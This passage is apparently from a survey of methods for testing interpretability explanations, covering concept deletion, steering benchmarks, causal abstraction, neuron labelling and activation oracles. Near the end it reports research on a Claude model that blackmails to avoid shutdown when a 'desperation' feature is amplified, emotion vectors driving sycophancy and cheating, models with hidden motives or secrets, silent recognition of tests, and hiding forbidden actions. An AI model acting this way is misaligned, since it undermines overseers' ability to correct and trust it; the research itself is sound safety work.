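When a language model answers "green" to the question "What is the color of grass?", several of its features that seem to represent green are active. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, compared two of them, A and B, which activate on similar texts about green and promote words for green. Inhibiting B changed the answer to "red", but inhibiting A did not change it. A seems to relate to the colour codes used in web pages. When the model was asked for the code for green, inhibiting A changed its answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

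The correlation between a feature and the answer would not have been enough to distinguish A from B. A concept score can correlate with an output because the network uses the concept, or because it uses something else that tends to occur with the concept. To find out which, researchers change the concept in the activation or in the input, and some test a whole proposed algorithm at once.

### Deleting and inserting concepts

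A common test for image classifiers removes concepts from the activation one at a time, starting with the most important, and records the accuracy after each removal. Suppose accuracy falls from 1 to 0.4, 0.1 and 0 as we remove three concepts. The area above this curve is 0.67 of the total area. If we removed the concepts in the opposite order, accuracy might fall from 1 to 0.9, 0.6 and 0, and the area would be only 0.33. A larger area indicates a better ranking. Concept insertion starts from a blank activation and adds the concepts back, so a good ranking restores accuracy quickly.

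Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, used both tests to argue that concept extraction should take the classifier's output into account. They began with pictures that the network ResNet-34 classified correctly. When they replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstructions, the network recognised only 40 per cent of the trains. Their own method, FACE, therefore adds a term to non-negative factorisation and minimises

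½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ))

A contains the activations, UWᵀ contains their reconstructions, and h gives the class probabilities. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises concepts that change the prediction. The table shows results for ResNet-34 on ImageNet. ICE is an older factorisation method, unrelated to the ICE that extracts concepts from a single image.

| Method | Squared error | KL divergence | Deletion | Insertion |
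|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 | 0.908 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 | 0.932 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 | 0.969 |

FACE had the worst reconstruction but did best on every other measure. It also had the highest deletion and insertion scores on the other two datasets and with a second network, though its lead over CRAFT in deletion was small (0.635 against 0.604) on a dataset of faces with only four classes.

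Bhusal and colleagues also guarantee that the absolute differences between the original and new probabilities add up to at most √(2 · KL). With a KL divergence of 0.220, this limit is 0.66, so a third of the probability could move from one class to another. The guarantee is much weaker than the test results.

Both tests, like completeness, would reward a dictionary that concentrates the evidence for a class in a single vector. FACE's importance scores are more concentrated than CRAFT's. Bhusal and colleagues count this as an advantage because short explanations are easier to read, but they haven't tested whether people understand the concepts. For the class "gray hair", FACE's top concept covers parts of the face, and Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on facial features. The deletion test supports the claim that this concept's vector matters, but the name "facial features"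 comes from looking at the pictures.

### Activations the network never meets

Deleting a concept can also produce an activation unlike any that a real picture produces. Suppose "brightness" has a strength between 8 and 10 in every real picture, and the next layer subtracts ReLU(5 − brightness) from the score for "rabbit". Brightness then doesn't affect the score of any real picture. But deleting it sets its strength to 0 and lowers the score by 5, so a deletion test would rank it as important. Insertion starts from a blank activation, which is even further from what real pictures produce.

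Another option is to replace the strength with its average, here about 9, which correctly leaves the score unchanged. This works less well for a concept whose strength is always either 0 or 10, because its average of 5 never occurs. Copying the value from another real input avoids that problem, but it can still produce a new combination, such as a picture of a cellar with the brightness of a snowfield.

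### Editing one fact at a time

RAVEL, a benchmark that Jing Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether a method can edit one attribute of an entity without altering the others. For example, a language model can give the country, continent and language of Paris. The analyst takes the part of the activation for "Paris" that supposedly stores the country and replaces it with the same part of the activation for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give Europe as its continent and French as its language.

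An edit that does nothing gets a combined score of about 0.5, and so does one that replaces everything about Paris with everything about Tokyo. It is therefore better to report separately how often edits change the target fact and how often they preserve the others, especially since SAEs with partly random weights came close to trained ones on the combined score.

RAVEL also assumes that the attributes are separate inside the model. If a model derives the continent from the country, a perfect edit of the country would also change Paris's continent to Asia, and RAVEL would count that as a mistake.

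### Changing the text instead

Changing the input avoids unnatural activations as long as the new input is itself natural. It also requires no access to the inside of the model. The causal concept effect of changing a concept C from c to c′ is

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

where f(X) is the model's output and E is the average over texts. The word "do" means that we set the concept ourselves instead of selecting texts that happen to have it. If restaurants with good food usually have good service too, comparing reviews that praise the food with reviews that criticise it also compares the service. For a single text, the effect is the output for the changed text minus the output for the original.

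Text in which the concept has been changed is hard to get. For CEBaB, a 2022 benchmark of restaurant reviews, people edited reviews to change, for instance, the opinion of the food. Many popular explanation methods estimated the effects of such changes on a model's output no better than a simple baseline that looks for another review with the desired concepts. But the reviews are short and involve only four concepts, and each edit is one person's guess at how the review would have read if the concept had been different.

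*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) generates its texts from a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each concept from the concepts that influence it plus random noise. GPT-4o then writes a text from the resulting values. To keep the texts from all sounding alike, GPT-4o also receives a persona, such as the writer's hobbies and motives, and a template that fixes the text's structure. It always chooses the most probable next token, so two texts never differ by chance alone.

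### A counterfactual, step by step

Suppose a much simplified model of job applicants has the equation

experience = education + noise

and an applicant has an education of 1 (a bachelor's degree) and an experience of 3. To find out how a master's degree would have changed the application, we

1. work out the applicant's noise, which is 3 − 1 = 2,
2. set education to 2, and
3. recompute everything that depends on it, which gives an experience of 2 + 2 = 4.

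GPT-4o then rewrites the personal statement with the new values, keeping the same persona and template. If the classifier's probability for "outstanding" rises from 0.30 for the original to 0.55 for the new version, the effect of education is 0.25.

Editing only the degree might give a probability of 0.40, an effect of 0.10. The other 0.15 comes from the additional experience. Both 0.25, the total effect of education, and 0.10, its direct effect, are correct. LIBERTy uses the total effect as its reference, so a method would score lower for correctly reporting how much the "education" direction in the activation contributes. LIBERTy is therefore better suited to testing answers to questions such as "Would this applicant have done better with a master's degree?" than to testing claims about a network's internal concepts.

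### How far from ideal?

LIBERTy has three datasets. In the first, a model predicts a nurse's risk of violence at work from an interview; in the second, a disease from a forum post about symptoms; and in the third, an applicant's quality from a personal statement. Each causal model has at least eight concepts, and the texts average more than 300 words. Toker and colleagues explained five classifiers, three trained on this data and two (Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-4o) used without further training.

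They report two measures. The error distance measures how far the estimated effect is from the true one, and 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness is how often a method correctly ranks two concept changes by how much they raise a class's probability, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
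| Matching by concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by a network without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the activation | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The matching methods look for an existing text that has the changed concept and otherwise resembles the original, then compare the classifier's outputs for the two. The best method scored about halfway between guessing and perfect order. It scored much higher for the classifier DeBERTa (0.88) than for GPT-4o (0.70), probably because the network that finds the matches had learned the same task as DeBERTa.

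None of the matching methods use the activations of the classifier they explain, and only two of the eight methods tested use directions in those activations. One is erasure, which Toker and colleagues could test only on the disease posts and with open models, and it came last. The other combines ConceptSHAP with TCAV and ranks concepts for a whole dataset. In each of the two examples they list, it identified only one of the three most influential concepts. These results are discouraging for concept vectors, even allowing for the mismatch between total and direct effects.

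Rewriting by a language model had beaten matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suspect that it did well there because CEBaB's reference texts are themselves human edits, which language models are good at imitating. On LIBERTy, a rewrite also has to include the indirect consequences of the change.

They also found that the outputs of Llama and GPT-4o depended less on demographic concepts than those of the other classifiers, which they attribute to training against bias. But these two models had never seen the benchmark's data, so they had no chance to learn its effects. One exception is that race changed GPT-4o's predictions for the nurses more than it changed any other classifier's (0.724, against a true effect of 0.484).

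### Recognising a concept and steering with it

If a vector represents "baseball" to the network, adding it to the activations should make the model write about baseball. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested this with 500 concepts at each of four layers in two Gemma-2 models. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the user's instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The total is the harmonic mean

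3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a text that mentions baseball constantly but ignores the instruction gets 0.

The same study measured how well each method detects concepts, using the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Vector trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
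| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear classifier is among the best at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering. Choosing SAE features that detect the concept better didn't improve steering.

For example, suppose the concept adds c times (1, 0) to the activation and something unrelated adds n times (1, 1), so the activation is (c + n, n). The best detector is (1, −1), because the unrelated part cancels and the dot product is exactly c. But adding (1, −1) to the activation also lowers the second number, which has nothing to do with the concept. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept points along (1, 0), the right direction for steering.

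Prompting means telling the model to include the concept. Its higher score is a good reason to prefer it for controlling a model, but it isn't a fair standard for judging whether a concept vector is faithful, because these models were trained extensively to follow instructions. The low score for SAEs is more relevant to faithfulness. It could mean that the features have little effect, or that their labels are wrong. Wu and colleagues took the labels from an automatic pipeline and accept that its shallow descriptions are partly responsible for the low score.

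### Features that act on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, suggest a further reason. Some features mainly respond to the input, while others mainly promote certain words in the output. To score features on these two roles, they first find the 20 tokens that a feature's vector promotes most when multiplied directly by the model's output matrix. The feature's input score is the share of the tokens activating it most strongly that appear on this list. For the output score, they strongly amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check how probable the highest-ranked token on the list becomes.

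One feature in Gemma-2 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Steering with it had no visible effect at first and then made the model repeat "school". A feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at the right strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Few features scored high on both. Features with high input scores were common in early layers, and those with high output scores were common in late layers.

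Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's SAE test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with a high output score.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, AxBench's figures | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, but much of it appeared before they selected any features. Their repetition may have scored higher because of different instructions or an unstable judge. Selection itself multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. The selected features are also an easier set, because the other methods had to steer toward every concept in the benchmark. Still, a quick intervention on one neutral prompt predicts steering better than the texts that activate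 a feature do.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, disagree in part. They labelled SAE features by matching them with users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several forums, steering came close to AxBench's result for LoRA but remained below prompting. Dropping the output score from their selection made only a modest difference, so the texts that activate a feature can predict its effect rather well if the labels are good. Their labels are also simpler than AxBench's, which helped prompting too. They describe steering as "controlled" damage to the model, useful for checking what a feature does but less useful in a product.

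### Which features will steer?

Testing every feature takes a lot of compute, so Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to predict the effect of amplifying a feature from the SAE's vectors alone. They measured how strongly they had to amplify a feature before a model refused 10 percentage points more requests. Features whose vectors had many close neighbours generally needed less amplification. The rank correlation was −0.55 at its strongest, in a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, and no stronger than −0.27 in Llama-3.1 8B. It disappeared in the deepest layer tested in Gemma-2-2B.

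One proposed explanation is that steering with one vector also moves the activation along overlapping vectors, which helps if those vectors promote refusal too. This can make steering easier, but it also makes the results harder to explain, because much of a feature's effect may come from the features it overlaps with.

Goel and colleagues looked at what a feature connects to. The "green" feature that changed the answer leads to a later feature for saying "green", and the other leads to features for colour codes. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which steered a given answer, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and guessing gives 0.5. When Claude was given only the texts that activate each feature, the score was 0.457. Adding the words each feature promotes lowered it to 0.446,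 and adding the connections as well lowered it to 0.355. The usual descriptions were therefore hardly better than guessing, though ten groups is a very small sample.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

The same group also compared several features for "desperation" in Claude Haiku 4.5, in a test scenario where the model could blackmail somebody to avoid being shut down. Only one of the features led the model to blackmail when amplified. Its connections suggested that it was involved in acting on desperation, while the other features seemed to be involved in talking about it.

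In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied such concepts more systematically in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words and averaged its activations over the stories for each emotion. They subtracted the mean for all emotions from each average, then removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral text.

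To test the vectors, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to have low ones (−0.74). The researchers then added a vector to the activations of the words that described half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of these activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would then be chosen 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" added, or 15 per cent with "hostile" added.

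Across 35 emotions, the correlation between an emotion's vector and the ratings predicted the effect of steering with that vector (r = 0.85). AxBench found no such agreement, but in this test all the vectors came from the same procedure and only one kind of behaviour was covered. Sofroniew and colleagues also report effects on blackmail, sycophancy and cheating at tasks, and stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

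The added vectors were half as long as a typical activation, which is a large change. The experiment shows that adding the vectors can change the model's choices. Testing whether its ordinary choices depend on them would require removing the vectors and seeing whether the preferences weaken.

### Matching a whole algorithm

An explanation may also describe several concepts and how the network combines them. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes a general theory for testing whether such explanations match what happens inside the model. Its basic test is the interchange intervention.

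Take the program from the first section that decides whether a sum is even by marking each number as odd or even and comparing the marks. To test whether a network works this way, we

1. run the network on 7 and 5, for which it answers "yes",
2. run it on 4 and 8, and record the part of the activation that supposedly stores the first mark, here "even",
3. run it on 7 and 5 again, but replace that part with the recorded one, and
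4. compare the new answer with the program's.

With the marks "even" and "odd", the program outputs "no". If that part of the activation stored the total instead, the network would have a total of 12 and still output "yes". The test can therefore distinguish two explanations that always agree on ordinary inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the program give the same output.

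A variable rarely has neurons of its own, so researchers transform the activation with an alignment map, swap some of the new coordinates and then reverse the transformation. They train the map to make the swaps succeed. The map is usually an orthogonal matrix, which rotates the activation and may also reflect it.

### When any network fits any algorithm

The theory itself allows any reversible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this makes the test empty. Their theorem assumes that

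- the possible inputs can be counted,
- different inputs have different activations in every layer,
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output,
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and
- the network solves the task.

Under these conditions, some alignment map makes any algorithm for the task match the network perfectly.

The map can work like a lookup table. Each pair of numbers has its own activation, so the map can identify the pair and write "odd, odd" into the first coordinates, even if the network never computes these marks. After the swap, the reverse map can pick an activation for which the remaining layers happen to output "no". The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

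The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that couldn't solve their task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Sutter and colleagues used a flexible nonlinear map to match an algorithm for this task perfectly to language models with random weights. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start of training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned, and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

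Restricting the map to linear functions therefore restores much of the test's value as evidence, because a rotation cannot work as a lookup table. But the test then assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, so it can't provide independent evidence that it does. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, since they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so the maps themselves may contribute to the score.

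A second restriction is that the map must work on inputs unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned map had low accuracy, as one would expect from memorised answers. It also makes sense to repeat the test on a network with random weights and trust only the difference between the two results. Swapping the strength of an SAE feature or another fixed concept vector avoids part of the problem, because nobody has trained the vector to make the swap succeed. Even if a linear map fails on new inputs, the network may still use the algorithm but store its variables nonlinearly.

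## Do the words attached to concepts describe what they respond to?

A network can rely on a concept vector that people have misnamed, and interventions may not expose the mistake. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine a pneumonia detector with a neuron that is labelled "lung opacity" but responds to the markings one hospital puts on its X-rays. Switching the neuron off would change diagnoses, as it would if the label were correct, and doctors would still draw the wrong conclusion.

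### How people make and score labels

People and language models usually name a neuron, an SAE feature or any other concept vector after the inputs that activate it most. The interpretability scores in the earlier sections measure how well a language model can use such a name to predict which texts activate the feature, although features from random networks can also score well. If people have already labeled the concepts in a set of images, one can instead name a neuron after the labeled concept that best matches its activity.

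With a threshold for counting a neuron as active, several scores are possible:

- **Precision** is the share of active inputs that contain the concept.
- **Recall** is the share of inputs containing the concept on which the neuron is active.
- **Overlap**, or intersection over union (IoU), is the number of inputs that are active and contain the concept, divided by the number that are active, contain the concept or both.
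- **Accuracy** is the share of all inputs on which the neuron and the label agree.

Suppose a neuron is active on 50 of 10,000 pictures, and 48 of those 50 show poodles. The collection has 60 pictures of poodles, 500 of dogs (including the poodles), and one of an accordion, which doesn't activate the neuron.

| Label | Precision | Recall | Overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.955 |
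| poodle | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.999 |
| accordion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.995 |

The label "dog" has high precision but low recall if nearly everything that activates a neuron is a dog, but the neuron doesn't respond to nine dogs out of ten. Looking only at the images that activate the neuron won't reveal the dogs it misses. Feature absorption causes the same problem when a dictionary entry labeled "animal" stays inactive on dogs. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare concepts because the wrong label "accordion" can score higher than "dog", since most images contain no accordion and don't activate the neuron.

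A prediction test can also fail to show that the label "dog" is too broad. If the test uses the 50 active pictures and 50 random inactive ones, only about two of the inactive ones will show a dog, so the label will be right about 96 per cent of the time. The test needs to include more inactive pictures of dogs to detect the problem.

### Formulas instead of single words

A single word may also be too simple to describe what a neuron responds to, so Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, use logical formulas. For example, they describe one neuron in an image classifier as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". These formulas combine labels rather than vectors, so they don't imply that any concept vectors are additive.

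They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes. The pictures came with 1,105 concepts marked pixel by pixel, including objects, parts, colours and whole scenes. For each neuron, they counted the most active 0.5 per cent of pixels as active and computed

IoU = (pixels that are active and fit the formula) / (pixels that are active, fit the formula or both)

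There are far too many formulas to try them all, so they used beam search. It starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each with every other concept using AND, OR and NOT, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length.

The average overlap rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas with up to ten concepts. Both scores are low. If the active and labelled areas were the same size, they would share 11 per cent of their pixels at the lower score and 18 per cent at the higher. Still, the formulas could correct a misleading word. The best single concept for one neuron was "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. A ten-concept formula reached 0.17 and listed tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, but excluded football fields.

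Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69 per cent responded to a meaningful combination of concepts, while the other 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated things. The words did not always name what the concepts in a meaningful combination had in common. For example, the neuron labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" responded to vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label.

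A neuron that closely fits a formula doesn't necessarily help the model predict correctly. The image classifier was more accurate when neurons with high overlap were active (a correlation of 0.31). A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it was less accurate when such neurons were active (a correlation of −0.60). The formulas for that model could mention only individual words, parts of speech and the number of shared words, so the neurons they fit best mostly implemented crude shortcuts. One was active when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second.

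### Does a longer formula explain more?

The best score can't fall when the search allows longer formulas, because the shorter ones remain available. Adding a concept with OR can raise the score even if most of the pixels it adds are outside the active area. Suppose the concept adds i new pixels inside the active area and e outside it. The overlap then changes from I/U to (I + i)/(U + e), which is higher whenever i/e is greater than I/U. At an overlap of 0.059, a concept improves the formula even if 16 of its new pixels miss the active area for every one that hits it.

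That is still more than ten times the hit rate of randomly chosen pixels, so the added concepts probably have some connection with the neuron. But the connection can be weak, and a list of ten weakly connected concepts doesn't describe the neuron well.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, raise a different objection, that these formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations. They divided each neuron's nonzero activations into five ranges with k-means and searched for a separate three-concept formula for each range. The table shows the average overlap for the same kind of network and how often the formula was a "default label".

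| Activations | Overlap | Default labels |
|---|---|---|
| lowest | 0.27 | 93% |
| second | 0.15 | 37% |
| middle | 0.12 | 1% |
| fourth | 0.10 | 0% |
| highest | 0.09 | 0% |

Default labels are formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", which fit almost every picture. La Rosa and colleagues got the same kind of formula for every activation range in untrained networks, so in a trained network it probably means that the neuron isn't detecting anything specific. The overlap is highest for these uninformative labels because low activations and common colours both cover large parts of most pictures.

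Some neurons become more specific as their activity rises, such as one that responds to streets in narrower and narrower contexts. Others respond to unrelated concepts in different ranges, such as one that responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks. Across all five ranges, La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85 per cent of neurons to respond to unrelated concepts, though they stress that this judgement is subjective. A label based only on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can therefore be correct and still leave out most of what the neuron responds to.

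### Better searches and error margins

Beam search can also miss the best formula, because it never returns to a combination it has dropped. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) present a search that is guaranteed to find it. For every partial formula, it calculates an upper limit on the overlap any extension could reach, and discards the formula if another is certain to do better. On a dataset with many overlapping concepts, this took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly as long as ordinary beam search. They estimate that trying every formula would take 400 million hours.

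Beam search had missed the best formula for 9 per cent of neurons in ResNet, 23 per cent in AlexNet and 39 per cent in DenseNet. But the best formulas scored only slightly higher than the ones it had found. For the affected neurons in DenseNet, the average overlap rose from 0.039 to 0.041, still close to the 0.04 below which researchers in this area often call a neuron uninterpretable. Poor search is therefore not the main reason for the low scores.

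Two formulas can also have the same score but different meanings. For one neuron, beam search found "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms to test this. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which excludes dining rooms only for flowers, and the dataset does show flowers in dining rooms.

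How much could a label's score change with a different set of pictures? Yan and colleagues derive error margins from the theory of machine learning. If an analyst chooses among m labels, the overlap measured for each should, with probability 1 − δ, lie within about

√(ln(2m/δ) / 2n)

of its true value, where n is the number of pictures that are active, contain the concept or both. For "dog" in the example above, n is 502. With 1,105 possible labels and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.10, as large as the overlap itself. Allowing formulas with up to three concepts increases m to about 12 billion and the margin to 0.16. This is a worst case, and real errors are usually smaller, but the more formulas one tries, the easier it is to find one that fits by accident. Counting pixels instead of pictures wouldn't solve this, because the pixels of one picture are not independent.

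To test how stable a neuron's label is, Yan and colleagues resampled the same pictures 100 times with replacement, labeled the neuron again each time, and reported a set of labels that covers at least 95 of the 100 runs. Labels based on marked image regions were fairly stable, but those from CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP instead, varied more and included odd choices such as "bibliographic".

They also prove a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right label, assuming that the right label is among the candidates and scores clearly higher than the rest. The limit is probably too high, because the proof treats the 100 runs as independent experiments although they all reuse the same pictures. Resampling also can't correct a biased collection. If every X-ray with lung opacity came from the hospital with the markings, "lung opacity" would win all 100 runs.

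### Reliable signals at the top

In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) give a reason to trust labels based on high activations, even if those activations show only part of what a concept responds to. They scored every token of a text or patch of an image by its dot product with a concept vector. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the same region scored fairly high for both "animal" and "person". Even in the layers where tokens with and without a concept differed most, only about 40 per cent of the tokens with the concept scored above the 98th percentile of those without it.

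The highest scores were much more reliable. For most concepts, detection worked best with a threshold so high that only 5 to 10 per cent of the concept's own tokens passed it. On a collection of everyday photographs, checking whether any token passed the threshold gave an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for averaging over all tokens and 0.69 for asking the model directly.

Goldberg and colleagues trace this to attention heads that both look for a concept and write it back into the activation. If token i has the score sᵢ, such a head changes it to

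sᵢ + λ Σ αᵢⱼsⱼ

where the weights αᵢⱼ are proportional to exp(γsᵢsⱼ) and add up to 1. Suppose one token scores 2, another scores 1 and twenty score 0, with λ = γ = 1. After one step, the scores are 3.42, 1.58 and 0.14. The gap between the top two has grown from 1 to 1.84, and the next gap only to 1.44, because the strongest token pays the most attention to itself. After many steps the relative differences among the top tokens would disappear again, but real networks have too few layers for that.

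A very high score is good evidence that the concept is present, which supports naming a vector after its strongest examples. A low score on a single token is only weak evidence that the concept is absent, since most tokens that show a person have unremarkable scores for "person". Most pictures of a concept contain at least one high-scoring token, so recall is much better for whole pictures than for single tokens.

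This doesn't settle how broad the name should be. Goldberg and colleagues mostly knew in advance what each vector was for, whereas somebody who sees only the top examples still has to choose between "poodle" and "dog". The finding also applies least to SAE features, which are the ones people most often label from top examples. For these features, detection worked about equally well with high and low thresholds, probably because SAE training already suppresses weak activity.

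### Asking a model about activations

All of these methods give each concept one fixed label. Another approach is to train a language model to describe whole activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models that receive activations along with a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?", and answer in words. The question contains placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the activation v is added at a placeholder whose own activation is h:

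h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

This gives v the same length as h, so activations from different layers have a similar influence.

The training data consisted of about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answered questions about the instructions a model had received. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, it predicted up to 20 tokens before or after those that produced the activations. This task requires no labels and works with any text.

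Nobody knows the correct description of an ordinary activation, so Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to keep known secrets. They used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. On models that secretly follow encoded instructions, it was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent. The secrets weren't in the oracle's training data and the words didn't appear in the prompts, so the oracle must have got them from the activations.

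In ordinary use it is harder to rule out that the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and answers from that, as any reader of the text could. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) call this text inversion in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They also found that the oracles often invented details or gave answers too vague to be wrong. To address these problems, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write better training questions by splitting a model's written reasoning in two and asking about the later part. It chose questions that are hard to answer from the earlier text but whose answers the model's activations might already contain. Together with other changes, such as using activations from five layers, this raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is the score for guessing.

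The new oracles still often invented details. One can filter their answers by asking the same question ten times and accepting an answer only if at least eight agree. On the secret-word task, this raised the share of correct answers from 47 to 94 per cent, but left only 19 per cent of cases with an answer. Like "dog" in the table, the filtered oracle has high precision and low recall. A wrong answer would also pass the filter if the oracle gave it every time.

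### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Natural language autoencoders can be trained without questions that have known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into text, and the other rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for close reconstructions. An SAE also encodes and reconstructs activations, but it uses a list of feature strengths instead of a paragraph.

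The reward doesn't require the text to be true, so a false sentence can help if it points the second model toward the right region of activation space, and simply restating the input could help too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly favours faithful explanations, though they found that the texts became more informative as training went on. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives an example of a text quoting "Wearing my white jacket" from a conversation that didn't contain the phrase. Anyone with the transcript can catch such an error, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes instead of relying on single statements, and tries to confirm them with other methods.

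One test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive that caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor with the autoencoder failed in most attempts but found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of them, compared with less than 3 per cent for an auditor with other tools.

Anthropic also found signs that Claude recognised tests without saying so. References to being tested appeared in the descriptions for 26 per cent of the problems in a coding benchmark and less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. Given this difference, the autoencoder probably does not insert them at random, but it could still be reacting to text that looks like a test, whether or not Claude treats it as one.

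The autoencoder also takes a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation. The Jacobian lens takes much less. It uses one linear map per layer to read out tokens for the concepts in an activation, so it can't make up a story, but it can't express a full thought either. In the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey describe an improved version that more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

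### Two teams change their priorities

Tools like these fit a wider change in the goals of interpretability research. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They wanted to work directly on problems that matter for developing artificial general intelligence safely, choose those where their skills help most, and measure progress by experiment. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda recommended tasks that researchers can test on today's models. He named as an influence Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being tested.

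Anthropic's own team followed a year later. It had long aimed to break networks into interpretable components and fully explain how these work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now favours research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Explaining the mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is working better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools.

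Another of Lindsey's reasons is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less than it used to. Investigators also want to know what models were "thinking" when they attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

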